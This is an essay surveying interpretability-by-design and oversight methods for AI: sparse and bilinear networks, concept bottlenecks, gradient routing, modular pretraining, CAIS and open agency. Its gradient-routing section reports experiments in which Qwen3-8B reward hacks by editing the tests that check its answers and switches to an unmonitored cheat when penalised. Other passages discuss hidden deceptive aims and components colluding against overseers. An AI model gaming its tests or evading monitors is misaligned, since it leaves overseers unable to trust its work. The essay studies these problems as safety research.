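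Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. Fixing a node at its average is a weaker test than giving it any value it takes on real text, and their circuits did much worse under the stricter test. The bracket prediction is stronger evidence because it held in the complete model on inputs the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit.

Sheng and Fu (2026) show in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* how easily a method can affect the conclusion. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in short logical proofs, at several levels of sparsity. When they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in a dense and a sparse model, the two models seemed to share much of their mechanism. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random. The overlap in the connections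 between components was low, sometimes close to chance.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then proposes short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speech". A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75 per cent of the lost performance and restoring it only elsewhere recovers no more than 25 per cent. Rules that apply to more than half of all positions don't count.

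In a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15 per cent of the sampled non-zero weights had a rule for when the weight matters that held up in repeated tests on new text. The figure was 0.4 per cent for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, but the two models were trained on different data. A fairer comparison is between a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on the same stories with the same architecture, where the figures were 9.6 and 1.5 per cent. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short explanation, and a rule for when a weight matters does not fully explain what it does.

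### Parts that discourage sharing

Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, changed the network much less. They left all the connections in place and replaced only the non-linear function in the feed-forward block with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with most of the total going to the largest. SoLU multiplies each number by its share, so it leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. This weakens a feature spread over many neurons much more than one that uses a single neuron, so training favors a separate neuron for each feature.

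On its own, this made models perform as if they were 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a normalisation step, which rescales the block's output to a standard size. Their models, which had up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, then performed about as well as ordinary models.

To measure readability, three of the researchers looked at text on which a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two deciding whether one idea explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35 to 60 per cent. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. The researchers don't know why the gain shrank, but larger models may represent ideas that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

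The normalisation step that restored performance probably also restored superposition. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread across many neurons, but normalisation can enlarge it again before it reaches the next layer. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, the neuron's weak responses included many more unrelated words than before. Someone who looked only at the strong responses could think they understood the layer while missing features the model relied on. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU a net gain. They later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron with a clear meaning when it fires strongly may have other meanings when it fires weakly.

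In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) apply a stricter rule that leaves no faint responses to enlarge. Each feed-forward block in their main model has 8,192 neurons, and the model keeps only the eight largest activations at each position, setting the rest to zero. They trained it on short children's stories. To score a neuron, GPT-4o-mini described the text on which the neuron fired most strongly, then used that description to predict whether the neuron would fire on new examples. The average accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A dense model with the same error in predicting text scored 0.605, and one with equally wide layers scored 0.667.

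The penalty was smaller than for sparse weights, at least at this scale. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same prediction error. Very wide layers also had many neurons that almost never fired. The model has only five layers, so nobody knows whether the result would hold at the sizes where SoLU's benefit faded.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary dense block to imitate one of the sparse blocks. Each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse ones, which is a direct measure of how much superposition can compress. They also used the sparse model to test how well standard tools find features, and the tools recovered them only partly even though the network has clear units. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the features found by a sparse autoencoder matched the model's real ones with an average score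 of 0.465. A related tool that learns how a block turns its input into its output scored 0.709.

Mixture-of-experts models seem a natural next step for this work, because a layer with enough small experts, only a few of them active at a time, might hold one feature in each expert, much as the sparse model does in each neuron. In ordinary mixture-of-experts models, however, the units that activate are still polysemantic, according to 2026 research cited by Korznikov and colleagues. This is to be expected, since designers add experts for speed and each expert is itself a dense network. Gao and colleagues think that experts with sparse weights could be easier to read and use less compute. Developers can also decide which expert learns which kind of knowledge, which makes the knowledge easier to locate but doesn't make the expert itself readable.

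### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer removes the on-off function from the feed-forward block. It multiplies the input by two matrices, W and V, and then multiplies the two results number by number:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

In an ordinary block, a weight's effect depends on which neurons the current input activates, so researchers can learn little from the weights alone. By contrast, each output of a bilinear layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, with fixed coefficients that researchers can calculate from the weights.

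Suppose the input has two numbers, a and b, and a unit computes (a + b) × (a − b). The result is always a² − b². The unit therefore responds positively to the size of a and negatively to the size of b, and nobody has to run the model on any text to find this out. For a layer with thousands of inputs, a standard procedure called eigendecomposition rewrites each output in the same form, as a weighted sum of squares:

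output = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each v is a pattern in the input, and its λ measures how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the output. If only a few λs are large, a person can describe the output with just those patterns.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found interpretable structure in the weights of models for small artificial tasks, image classification and language. They report that bilinear layers perform competitively with current designs and could replace them directly. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), found that adding noise during training and penalising large weights made this structure easier to interpret.

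This method takes little compute, but it explains only one layer at a time. Two stacked bilinear layers produce products of up to four inputs, and that maximum doubles with each added layer. The inputs to a deep layer are also outputs of earlier layers and may themselves be in superposition. If they are, a simple formula for the layer is of limited use because people don't know what its terms stand for.

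### Sending predictions through named concepts

In the designs so far, people still have to work out what each part means. A concept bottleneck fixes the meanings in advance. Koh and colleagues introduced it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), with a network in two parts:

concepts: ĉ = g(x)

prediction: ŷ = f(ĉ)

In one application, the input x is an X-ray of a knee. The first part of the network, g, estimates concepts such as "bone spurs", and the second part, f, uses only those estimates to predict how severe the arthritis is. If a doctor notices a bone spur that g missed, they can correct that estimate and have f recalculate the severity. They can't do this with an ordinary network because it has no single number for bone spurs that they could correct.

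Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the correct concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from its estimates. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to reduce a combined error:

total error = prediction error + λ × concept error

The developer chooses λ to set how much the concepts matter. All three versions predicted about as accurately as standard networks, which suggests that using named concepts need not reduce accuracy much on tasks like this.

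Preparing the data takes the most work, because people have to choose the concepts and label every training example with them. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) calls this one of the main limitations of the design. If the list of concepts leaves out something important, the model either loses that information or passes it on in some other way.

A correct concept label also doesn't guarantee that the model used the right evidence. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) used interpretability tools to check which parts of an image influenced each concept, and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A model might, for example, infer a bird's wing colour from its beak shape because it has learned which species have which wings. The label would then be right only for birds with their species'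 usual wing colour.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the value of a named concept carries information about something else. Suppose the severity of arthritis is 2 points for bone spurs plus 1 point for a narrowed joint, but the model has only one concept, "bone spurs". Joint training could produce these values:

| Bone spurs | Narrowed joint | True severity | Value of "bone spurs" | Prediction (5 × value − 1) |
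|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| No | No | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

If people count any value above 0.5 as "yes", the model identifies bone spurs correctly in every patient. A doctor would probably read 0.8 and 0.6 as different degrees of confidence, but the difference records the state of the joint. The model also predicts severity perfectly, although bone spurs are the only concept it is supposed to use.

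Correcting the model by hand then produces wrong predictions. If a doctor confirms the bone spurs in the first two patients and sets the value to 1, the model predicts a severity of 4 for both, which is higher than any real patient's. The correction erases the information about the joint and gives f a value that was absent from its training data.

Without leakage, this model's best predictions would be the group averages, 2.5 for patients with bone spurs and 0.5 for those without (if all four kinds of patient are equally common), and every prediction would be wrong by half a point. Leakage improves accuracy, so joint training encourages it whenever the list of concepts is incomplete.

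Independent training stops f from learning the code, because it trains f only on the correct yes-or-no labels. Sequential training does not reward g for creating a code, but f can still use any extra information that the estimates happen to contain. Developers could round every value to 0 or 1, but the model could then no longer express uncertainty about unclear X-rays. Even with rounding, a model with many concepts could use unusual combinations of yes and no as a code.

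*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the usual training method, which checks whether the concept can be predicted from the model's internal value, but not whether the value contains anything more. The paper proposes also checking whether the value can be predicted from the concept. In the table, 0.8 and 0.6 both have the label "bone spurs: yes", so the label isn't enough to predict which value occurs, and training would penalise the difference.

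### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, has built concept bottlenecks into a language model large enough to be useful. *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a diffusion model that fills in text in blocks. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company claims that people can trace any token the model writes to the relevant part of the prompt, to concepts they can understand and to the model's training data. It also claims that users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model, and that this can replace thousands of safety training examples.

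Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. In June 2026, the company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* claimed that capability and interpretability improve together as models grow, over a thousandfold range of training computation. These are all the developer's own results. If independent researchers confirmed the scaling claim, it would be the best evidence so far against a necessary trade-off between the two.

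The bottleneck may also be less strict than it sounds. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a module that forces every prediction through concepts people can interpret. But *Steerling-8B Demo*, a page by an outside developer, describes the model's internal state as a combination of known and unknown concepts, and the Guide Labs software page also lists a small correction term. The unknown concepts and the correction term can affect the output without passing through a named concept. The known concepts might also carry information that their names don't describe, and nothing published so far rules this out.

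A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a different objection, that the model's concept labels could look sensible without having caused its choices. The post interprets the design as an ordinary diffusion model with a layer of concepts just before the output, trained so that those concepts match human labels. Training against classifiers that read a model's vectors carries a similar risk.

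If suppressing a concept reliably changes the text in the expected way, the concept has some effect on the output, which answers part of the objection. But this doesn't show how much of the output the named concepts explain. Researchers could measure that by removing the unknown concepts and the correction term and checking how much of the model's ability remains. If the concepts do sit just before the output, all the layers below them are as hard to read as in any other network. A plan could form in those layers and reach the concept layer only as a choice of topic or tone.

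### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for building models whose workings can be traced in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that an explanation added to an opaque model must sometimes be wrong about it, because if the explanation always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. She therefore thought that developers in criminal justice or medicine should use models that people can understand directly.

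Rudin also rejected the common belief that such models have to be less accurate. One of her examples was a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences. It predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system used in American courts. She suggested that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

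The usual reply to Rudin is that her evidence comes mainly from tasks with a few inputs that are already meaningful, such as age and previous offences. A language model receives thousands of tokens whose meanings depend on one another, and it has to learn its own concepts from them. Rudin did limit her strongest claim about accuracy to data with meaningful features, though she also described interpretable networks for recognising images. Elhage and colleagues point out that a neural network could be replaced with a simple linear formula, which would be easy to interpret but would probably perform very poorly.

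For language models, Rudin's point about explanations holds up better than her point about accuracy. Drori's objections to small circuits reflect a similar worry, that a neat account of a model can differ from what the model does. But a penalty of at least a hundredfold is hard to reconcile with the idea that readability comes without one. SoLU had almost no penalty, probably because it let unreadable features back in. Gao and colleagues also allow that very capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case no equally capable simple model would exist.

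### Circuits and a model's aims

A circuit can explain how a model does a particular task and predict when it will fail, as the bracket circuit did. This is useful for finding faults in the model, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's goals. A coding model that has learned to fix bugs and one that has learned only to pass the tests both need to close strings correctly, and their circuits for doing so could be identical.

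They would differ in how they choose between actions, and that mechanism is probably much larger. In a comment on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), the Alignment Forum post announcing the sparse-weights work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to circuits for high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, and think people may need AI systems to help interpret them.

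Researchers also have to choose a task before they can search for its circuit. They can look for a mechanism behind deception if they have examples of deception, but they have no examples of an aim that has never affected the model's behaviour. To rule out a hidden aim, they would need to account for nearly everything in the network, including the parts that seem to do nothing on the tasks they tested. They are a long way from doing that, since 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in a small sparse model still lack a reliable short explanation. According to Elhage and colleagues, even labelling every neuron wouldn't be enough, because understanding millions of neurons separately doesn't explain how the network works as a whole.

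A more limited goal may be realistic. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a frontier model only on a narrow set of inputs that matter for safety, such as those involving deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. Researchers could then look for the signals that determine whether the model tells the truth, and use the bridges to test whether changing those signals changes the frontier model's behavior. So far they have shown that the method works for quotation marks and, less strongly, for colons.

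## Confining knowledge and skills to separate parts of a network

Developers who can't trace every connection in a network might still be able to oversee it if they know what its larger parts do. For example, if everything a model knew about virology sat in one group of neurons that did nothing else, they could study that group on its own, monitor when it became active, or delete it before release, without understanding the individual neurons.

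### Whether trained networks form clusters

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for such groups in ordinary trained networks. They treated each network as a set of neurons joined by lines, with the size of each weight as the thickness of the line. An algorithm then divided the neurons into 12 groups, cutting as few thick lines as it could. The score for a division is:

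n-cut = Σ (weight of connections leaving group i) / (weight of all connections of group i's neurons)

A low score means the groups are nearly separate. Twelve equal groups of randomly chosen neurons would score about 11, because eleven twelfths of each group's connections would lead outside it. Small untrained networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

Training usually lowered the score. Uneven weights alone can produce some clustering, so Filan and colleagues also compared each network with copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer. Large image classifiers were more clustered than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies, but some smaller ones were no more clustered than their copies. The difference in clustering between small networks and their shuffled copies was also larger when the task had two independent halves, such as recognising two digits side by side and adding them.

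*Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, 2024) describes pretrained models as highly unclusterable. This is compatible with networks being more clusterable than shuffled copies of themselves, which is a weak test. A network can pass it and still have strong connections between all its groups.

A cluster of connections may also have no distinct function. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found some evidence that clusters specialise. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) is more cautious about groups of attention heads that tend to be active together. One such group passed a statistical comparison with random groupings, but deleting it improved the model's predictions, especially on inputs unlike those used to find it.

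### What experts specialise in

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are already separate parts that the software can switch on and off. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested how clearly the neurons inside experts represent 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code. Across 12 models, a classifier that read a single neuron generally did better on experts than on ordinary dense blocks. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token.

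The comparison somewhat favours the experts. Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives a model with many experts more chances to succeed. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it.

They also had a language model describe hundreds of experts based on the text where each had the most effect. Few experts covered a broad subject such as biology. More of them did a narrow job, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Such narrow experts make a model easier to understand, but a developer who wanted to remove knowledge of virology would find no virology expert to delete.

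Experts also specialise more in some models than in others. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) measured how much weight experts received on Hebrew and on English text. In a Qwen model, 56.2 per cent of them received measurably more weight on one language than the other, compared with about a quarter in Nvidia's Nemotron. Experts that receive more weight on Hebrew can still be used for English, so deleting them would probably damage the model's English too.

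### Training for separate clusters

Researchers can also train a network to divide into separate parts. Filan and colleagues added a penalty that made a small network easier to cut into groups, with little loss of accuracy. The brain-inspired training method in *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) produced modular networks for many simple tasks, such as computing symbolic formulas.

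Golechha (2024) trained an image classifier with an "enmeshment loss", which penalises interaction between clusters. The clusters learned separate, smaller circuits for recognising different kinds of object. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) developed the method further and again found smaller circuits, but reported that the clusters didn't become more specialised by task. A penalty on connections encourages the network to divide but doesn't specify how, so the resulting parts needn't match any distinction people care about.

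### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the developer choose what each part learns. The method has three steps, which they call expand, route and ablate:

- The developer adds some extra neurons to the network and reserves them for the subject to be confined.
- During training, the whole network makes every prediction. When the text carries the label "virology", however, the program blocks or reduces the correction to the original neurons, so the reserved ones do most of the learning.
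- After training, the developer deletes the reserved neurons and briefly trains the remaining network on ordinary text to repair the damage.

In its simplest form, the correction to a weight w is:

change in w = −η · m · (∂loss/∂w)

This is an ordinary gradient step of size η, except for the mask m, which is 1 for weights that this piece of text may update and 0 for the rest.

Data filtering, which leaves the labelled text out of training, is easier and needs the same labels, so gradient routing is mainly worth using when the labels are incomplete. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one number in the vector that passes between a model's layers. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas, Sacramento and other related words, none of which they had routed. They call this absorption. Once the reserved part contains something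 useful for a subject, it also helps predict unlabelled text on that subject, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

Cloud and colleagues tested ways to remove knowledge from a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. They targeted knowledge of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up about a fifth of the total. When some of these stories were unlabeled, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than data filtering did, but it also made the model somewhat worse at the other stories.

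In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved region at first raised the model's error more on ordinary text than on biology text. They then trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text, and further on two biology examples to try to bring the knowledge back. After this, the error was 0.182 above its original level on biology text and 0.032 above it on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement hardly changed these results.

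### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme refined the method a year later. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

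| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient as it passed back through the neurons' activations, which also disturbed learning in earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues let the gradient pass and blocked only the final change to the weights, which did less harm to the rest of the model.

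They compared the result with models trained on filtered data. A weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. After deletion, their model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. The loss in its general ability was equivalent to training with 5 or 6 per cent less computation.

Wikipedia's labels are imperfect, because an article about a chemist may explain some cell biology. To measure the effect of missing labels exactly, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish, with a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. After deletion, the model had learned about as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, or less than 1 per cent as many. With filtering, the model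 would have learned from all 144 million. The leaked share was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

They then tried to restore the model's knowledge of biology by further training. Recovery took 350 steps with selective gradient masking, 350 with strict filtering and 325 with weak filtering. It took only 50 steps after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's representations of a subject. But a slightly weaker model may also relearn more slowly, and when Shilov and colleagues adjusted for this, the masked model's advantage over weak filtering disappeared in the later stages of recovery. Masking therefore seems about as durable as filtering, and much more durable than unlearning after training.

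### Modules for different users

In the largest test of removable knowledge so far, the company AE Studio worked with Anthropic to add four small modules to a transformer (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*). The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A hospital's researchers could use a version with the virology module on, while the public used one with all four off. One training run provides all 16 combinations of modules, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each.

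A model's knowledge of a subject was scored by how much training an ordinary model would need to predict text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 means the model did as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it did as well as the ordinary model after 60 per cent of its training. Scores rarely approach zero, because knowing general English helps a model predict text on any subject. In a test on children's stories, models that had never seen stories on a particular theme could still score 0.65 on it.

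With complete labels, the modules closely matched separately filtered models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In both, the gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew. But adding small adapters to a finished model, a standard and simpler technique, worked about as well. The modules did better when several were on at once and when half the training data had no labels. In the test with missing labels, scores on the removed subjects were 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters.

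Roland and colleagues did only one training run at each size from 2 billion parameters up. They don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. The Alignment Forum version of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* calls the research preliminary and says that Anthropic hasn't applied it to its production models.

### What resists removal

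Some skills overlap too much to separate. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model whose knowledge of biology was removed was also worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science than one trained with the weak filter. Better routing can reduce this kind of damage, but if two skills depend on the same facts, no method can delete one without affecting the other.

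Developers also have to decide before training which knowledge and skills to confine. If they discover a dangerous ability after release that they did not confine, they must retrain the model or use an unlearning method that further training can quickly undo.

Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could also restore deleted knowledge by pasting the missing information into the prompt, as with filtered models. A model that keeps learning while in use might relearn it. Shilov's and Roland's teams both measured prediction error on text, so nobody yet knows how much worse these models would be at an actual dangerous task.

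### Confining a tendency

Removing knowledge from a model doesn't change its goals. A model with the goal of deceiving its developers will still have that goal after its knowledge of virology is removed, though it may be able to do less harm. To confine a goal to one part of the network, developers would have to route examples of the model pursuing that goal to that part.

Cloud and colleagues tried a very simple version. They wanted an agent on a five-by-five grid to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. They could see which one it had reached in only some of the episodes, and the agent could tell which episodes those were. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid the ghost only in the episodes they could see. Gradient routing sent the training updates from diamonds and ghosts to two separate experts. With the ghost expert switched off, the agent headed for the diamond even in episodes they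 couldn't see. Gradient routing with 5 per cent of episodes visible did about as well as other methods with 30 per cent.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, and could cheat by changing the test that checked its answer. A monitor caught the model when it replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed the other kinds of cheating.

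When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped doing it but learned to remove one of the test's rules instead, which it did in about 26 per cent of its attempts. Korbak and colleagues had warned of this kind of effect. Ward and colleagues then left the reward unchanged and used the monitor only to decide which weights each attempt could update. The model cheated freely during training, but updates from flagged attempts changed only a removable set of neurons. After the researchers deleted those neurons, cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they deleted the same neurons without having routed any updates to them, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time.

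The main reason may be that once a model gets full marks with an easy cheat, training does little to push it towards others, so the undetected kinds never developed. That can't explain the result of a second experiment, in which Qwen3-32B was trained to imitate a fixed set of coding transcripts. Half of them contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. Even when a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 per cent. However, each method had only one training run, and without that prompt most methods had low rates of cheating anyway.

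These are the closest results so far to confining a goal, but nobody has shown that a network's goals can be confined in general. Developers can recognise cheating on a test in at least some cases, but the method fails if what the removable part learns from those cases doesn't carry over to the undetected ones. Developers would also have no examples of a well-hidden aim, as with the search for circuits. An aim such as gaining influence would use the same planning and knowledge as the model's ordinary work, which makes it harder to separate than a subject like virology.

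Researchers could test this by giving a model an aim that affects its behaviour in several unrelated tasks and labelling examples from only one. If deleting the reserved part stopped the aim from affecting any of the tasks and left the model's skills intact, that would be much better evidence. Ward and colleagues found a hint of transfer between tasks, since the part that had learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles sometimes produced other kinds of cheating in other environments.

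## AI systems assembled from separate components

Gradient routing and similar methods divide a single network into parts. Other researchers would divide the whole system, using separate models or programs for planning, judging and acting. Developers could then test or replace one component without retraining the rest. They could also check what one component passes to another, as long as people can read it.

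### Services instead of a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler points out that people who study superintelligent AI have usually imagined a single mind that rationally pursues its goals. He suggested looking instead at the task-performing systems that AI developers actually produce, and called the result comprehensive AI services (CAIS). According to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, an AI service delivers a bounded result for a particular task, using bounded resources and time.

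Suppose a company wants a better battery. One service searches the literature, another proposes materials, a third simulates them and a fourth writes instructions for the laboratory:

request → service with one task → result → check → next service

No single service can design a battery from start to finish, but the services can do it together. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) plays the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence. Such a system's products include agents, but agents aren't central to it. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* notes that the services can include AI research itself, so the system could improve without any component having the goal of improving itself.

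The safety argument is that each service stops when its task is done, so developers don't have to build a component with an open-ended goal or get such a goal exactly right.

A critic raised the main objection in a discussion with Drexler, arguing that the system will be too weak to matter if none of its services contains the core of intelligence. If one of them does, the critic said, developers face the whole alignment problem inside that service. Drexler replied that his argument doesn't require any limit on how intelligent the components are. It requires that they can't easily collude against the people using them, which he thinks developers can arrange.

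Language models have made the dilemma harder to dismiss. The same model can now search the literature, propose materials and write the instructions, so its role in the battery project is narrow only because someone assigned it a narrow task. The case for CAIS therefore has to depend on how people organise the work, since the components are no longer limited to one kind of task.

### Separating proposals, judgement and action

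Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, describes how people could organise very capable models for important tasks. An open agency is a set of components with different roles, in contrast to an opaque agent that does everything itself:

people set a goal → several models propose plans → other models criticise and compare them → people choose → further models carry out the plan in limited steps → people and models check the results

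This system does not carry out a plan until somebody approves it. The model that wrote the plan received its goal in a prompt and will receive a different goal in a later one, so it has no obvious reason to resist changes to that goal. If one critic misses a flaw in a plan, another may catch it. Because the plans are in text, people can read the system's planned actions at each handover between components.

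The components could still cooperate against the people in charge. Drexler argues that adding more AI systems makes this harder, because a large conspiracy fails if one member defects. He adds that developers can deliberately make the systems different. His argument is more convincing for models that different companies trained on different data than for a hundred copies of one model. Copies have the same weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes and respond to a suspicious plan in the same way.

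A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* argues that a system of many parts may defend its goals even if no part does, an objection that diversity among the parts doesn't answer. The commenter points out that good people can make up a corporation that does harm, because the organisation responds to pressures that no member chose, and that corporations, totalitarian governments and ant colonies can all be very hard to redirect. Whether an open agency would defend its goals in this way depends on its details, and the commenter wants researchers to analyse concrete designs.

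Critics also doubt that an arrangement with so many checks could act quickly enough to stop a dangerous AI agent built by someone else. Drexler accepts that such agents could emerge. He thinks many systems together could make the agents' most dangerous goals impossible to achieve, but that this may require a level of human coordination that is hard to reach.

### Supervising steps instead of results

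An open agency needs some way to train its components, and the choice of training affects whether their work stays readable. Ought (2022), a non-profit research organisation, set out two options in a post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. A system based on outcomes learns from final results. A system based on process consists of steps that people can understand, and people supervise each one:

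question → smaller tasks → a checked answer to each → combined answer

Ought gives the example of an AI system that advises a business. An outcome-based version learns from the returns that follow its decisions about trades, product launches and hiring, so it favours whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based version imitates decisions that a human supervisor, with help from AI tools, judges to be good in advance. An intermediate version also imitates these decisions, but uses an opaque predictor of long-term returns to choose between options that look about equally good. Ought also places CAIS between outcome-based and process-based systems, because each service has a clear role but may itself learn from results.

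Process supervision can work where results arrive too late to learn from, as with long-range forecasts and government policy. It also gives a model less reason to manipulate the measure of success. If the business advisor learns only from returns, it may discover that misleading the auditors increases returns. If it has to justify each step in advance, it would have to convince its supervisor to accept the step that misleads the auditors.

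One reader of the post replied that people can check only so much, and might do better to spend their effort defining good results than designing and improving a complicated process. That is a fair concern about effort, but a more serious problem for safety is that a supervisor can approve every step and still miss a harmful combination. For example, buying fertiliser, renting a van and looking up a building's opening hours are each ordinary, but together they could be preparation for a bombing.

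Some evidence comes from mathematics. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school math problems, with feedback either on final answers alone or on each step. Both methods produced about as many correct answers, but the models needed feedback on their steps, or a learned imitation of it, to reach those answers by correct reasoning. However, steps in school arithmetic are easier to check than steps in a business strategy.

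### LeCun's planner

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed a different division in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In slides for a talk at MIT, he presented it as a modular architecture for "objective-driven AI" (LeCun, 2023). A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts how actions would change that state. A cost module scores the predicted states, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. A configurator prepares the other modules for each task.

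In simplified form, the planner works like this:

s(t+1) = W( s(t), a(t) )

plan = the actions that minimise Σ [ C_task(s(t)) + C_guard(s(t)) ], for t = 1 to T

Here s(t) is the predicted state at step t, a(t) is an action and W is the world model. C_task measures how far the system is from completing its task, and C_guard adds a penalty for states the designers want to avoid.

When a guardrail is only one term in a sum, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Suppose a robot is fetching coffee and picks the route with the lowest total penalty. The direct route has a task penalty of 2 and passes close to a child, which adds a guardrail penalty of 5. A longer route has a task penalty of 4 and no guardrail penalty, so the robot takes the longer one. If the designers had set the guardrail penalty at 1, the direct route would have totaled 3 and the robot would have taken it. An infinite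 penalty would turn the guardrail into a ban, but a ban on any risk to a child could leave the robot unable to move.

The safety argument for LeCun's system is that people write its objective. The system acts only to reduce a cost function that its designers can inspect and change, whereas a language model's aims, if it has any, are somewhere in weights that nobody wrote.

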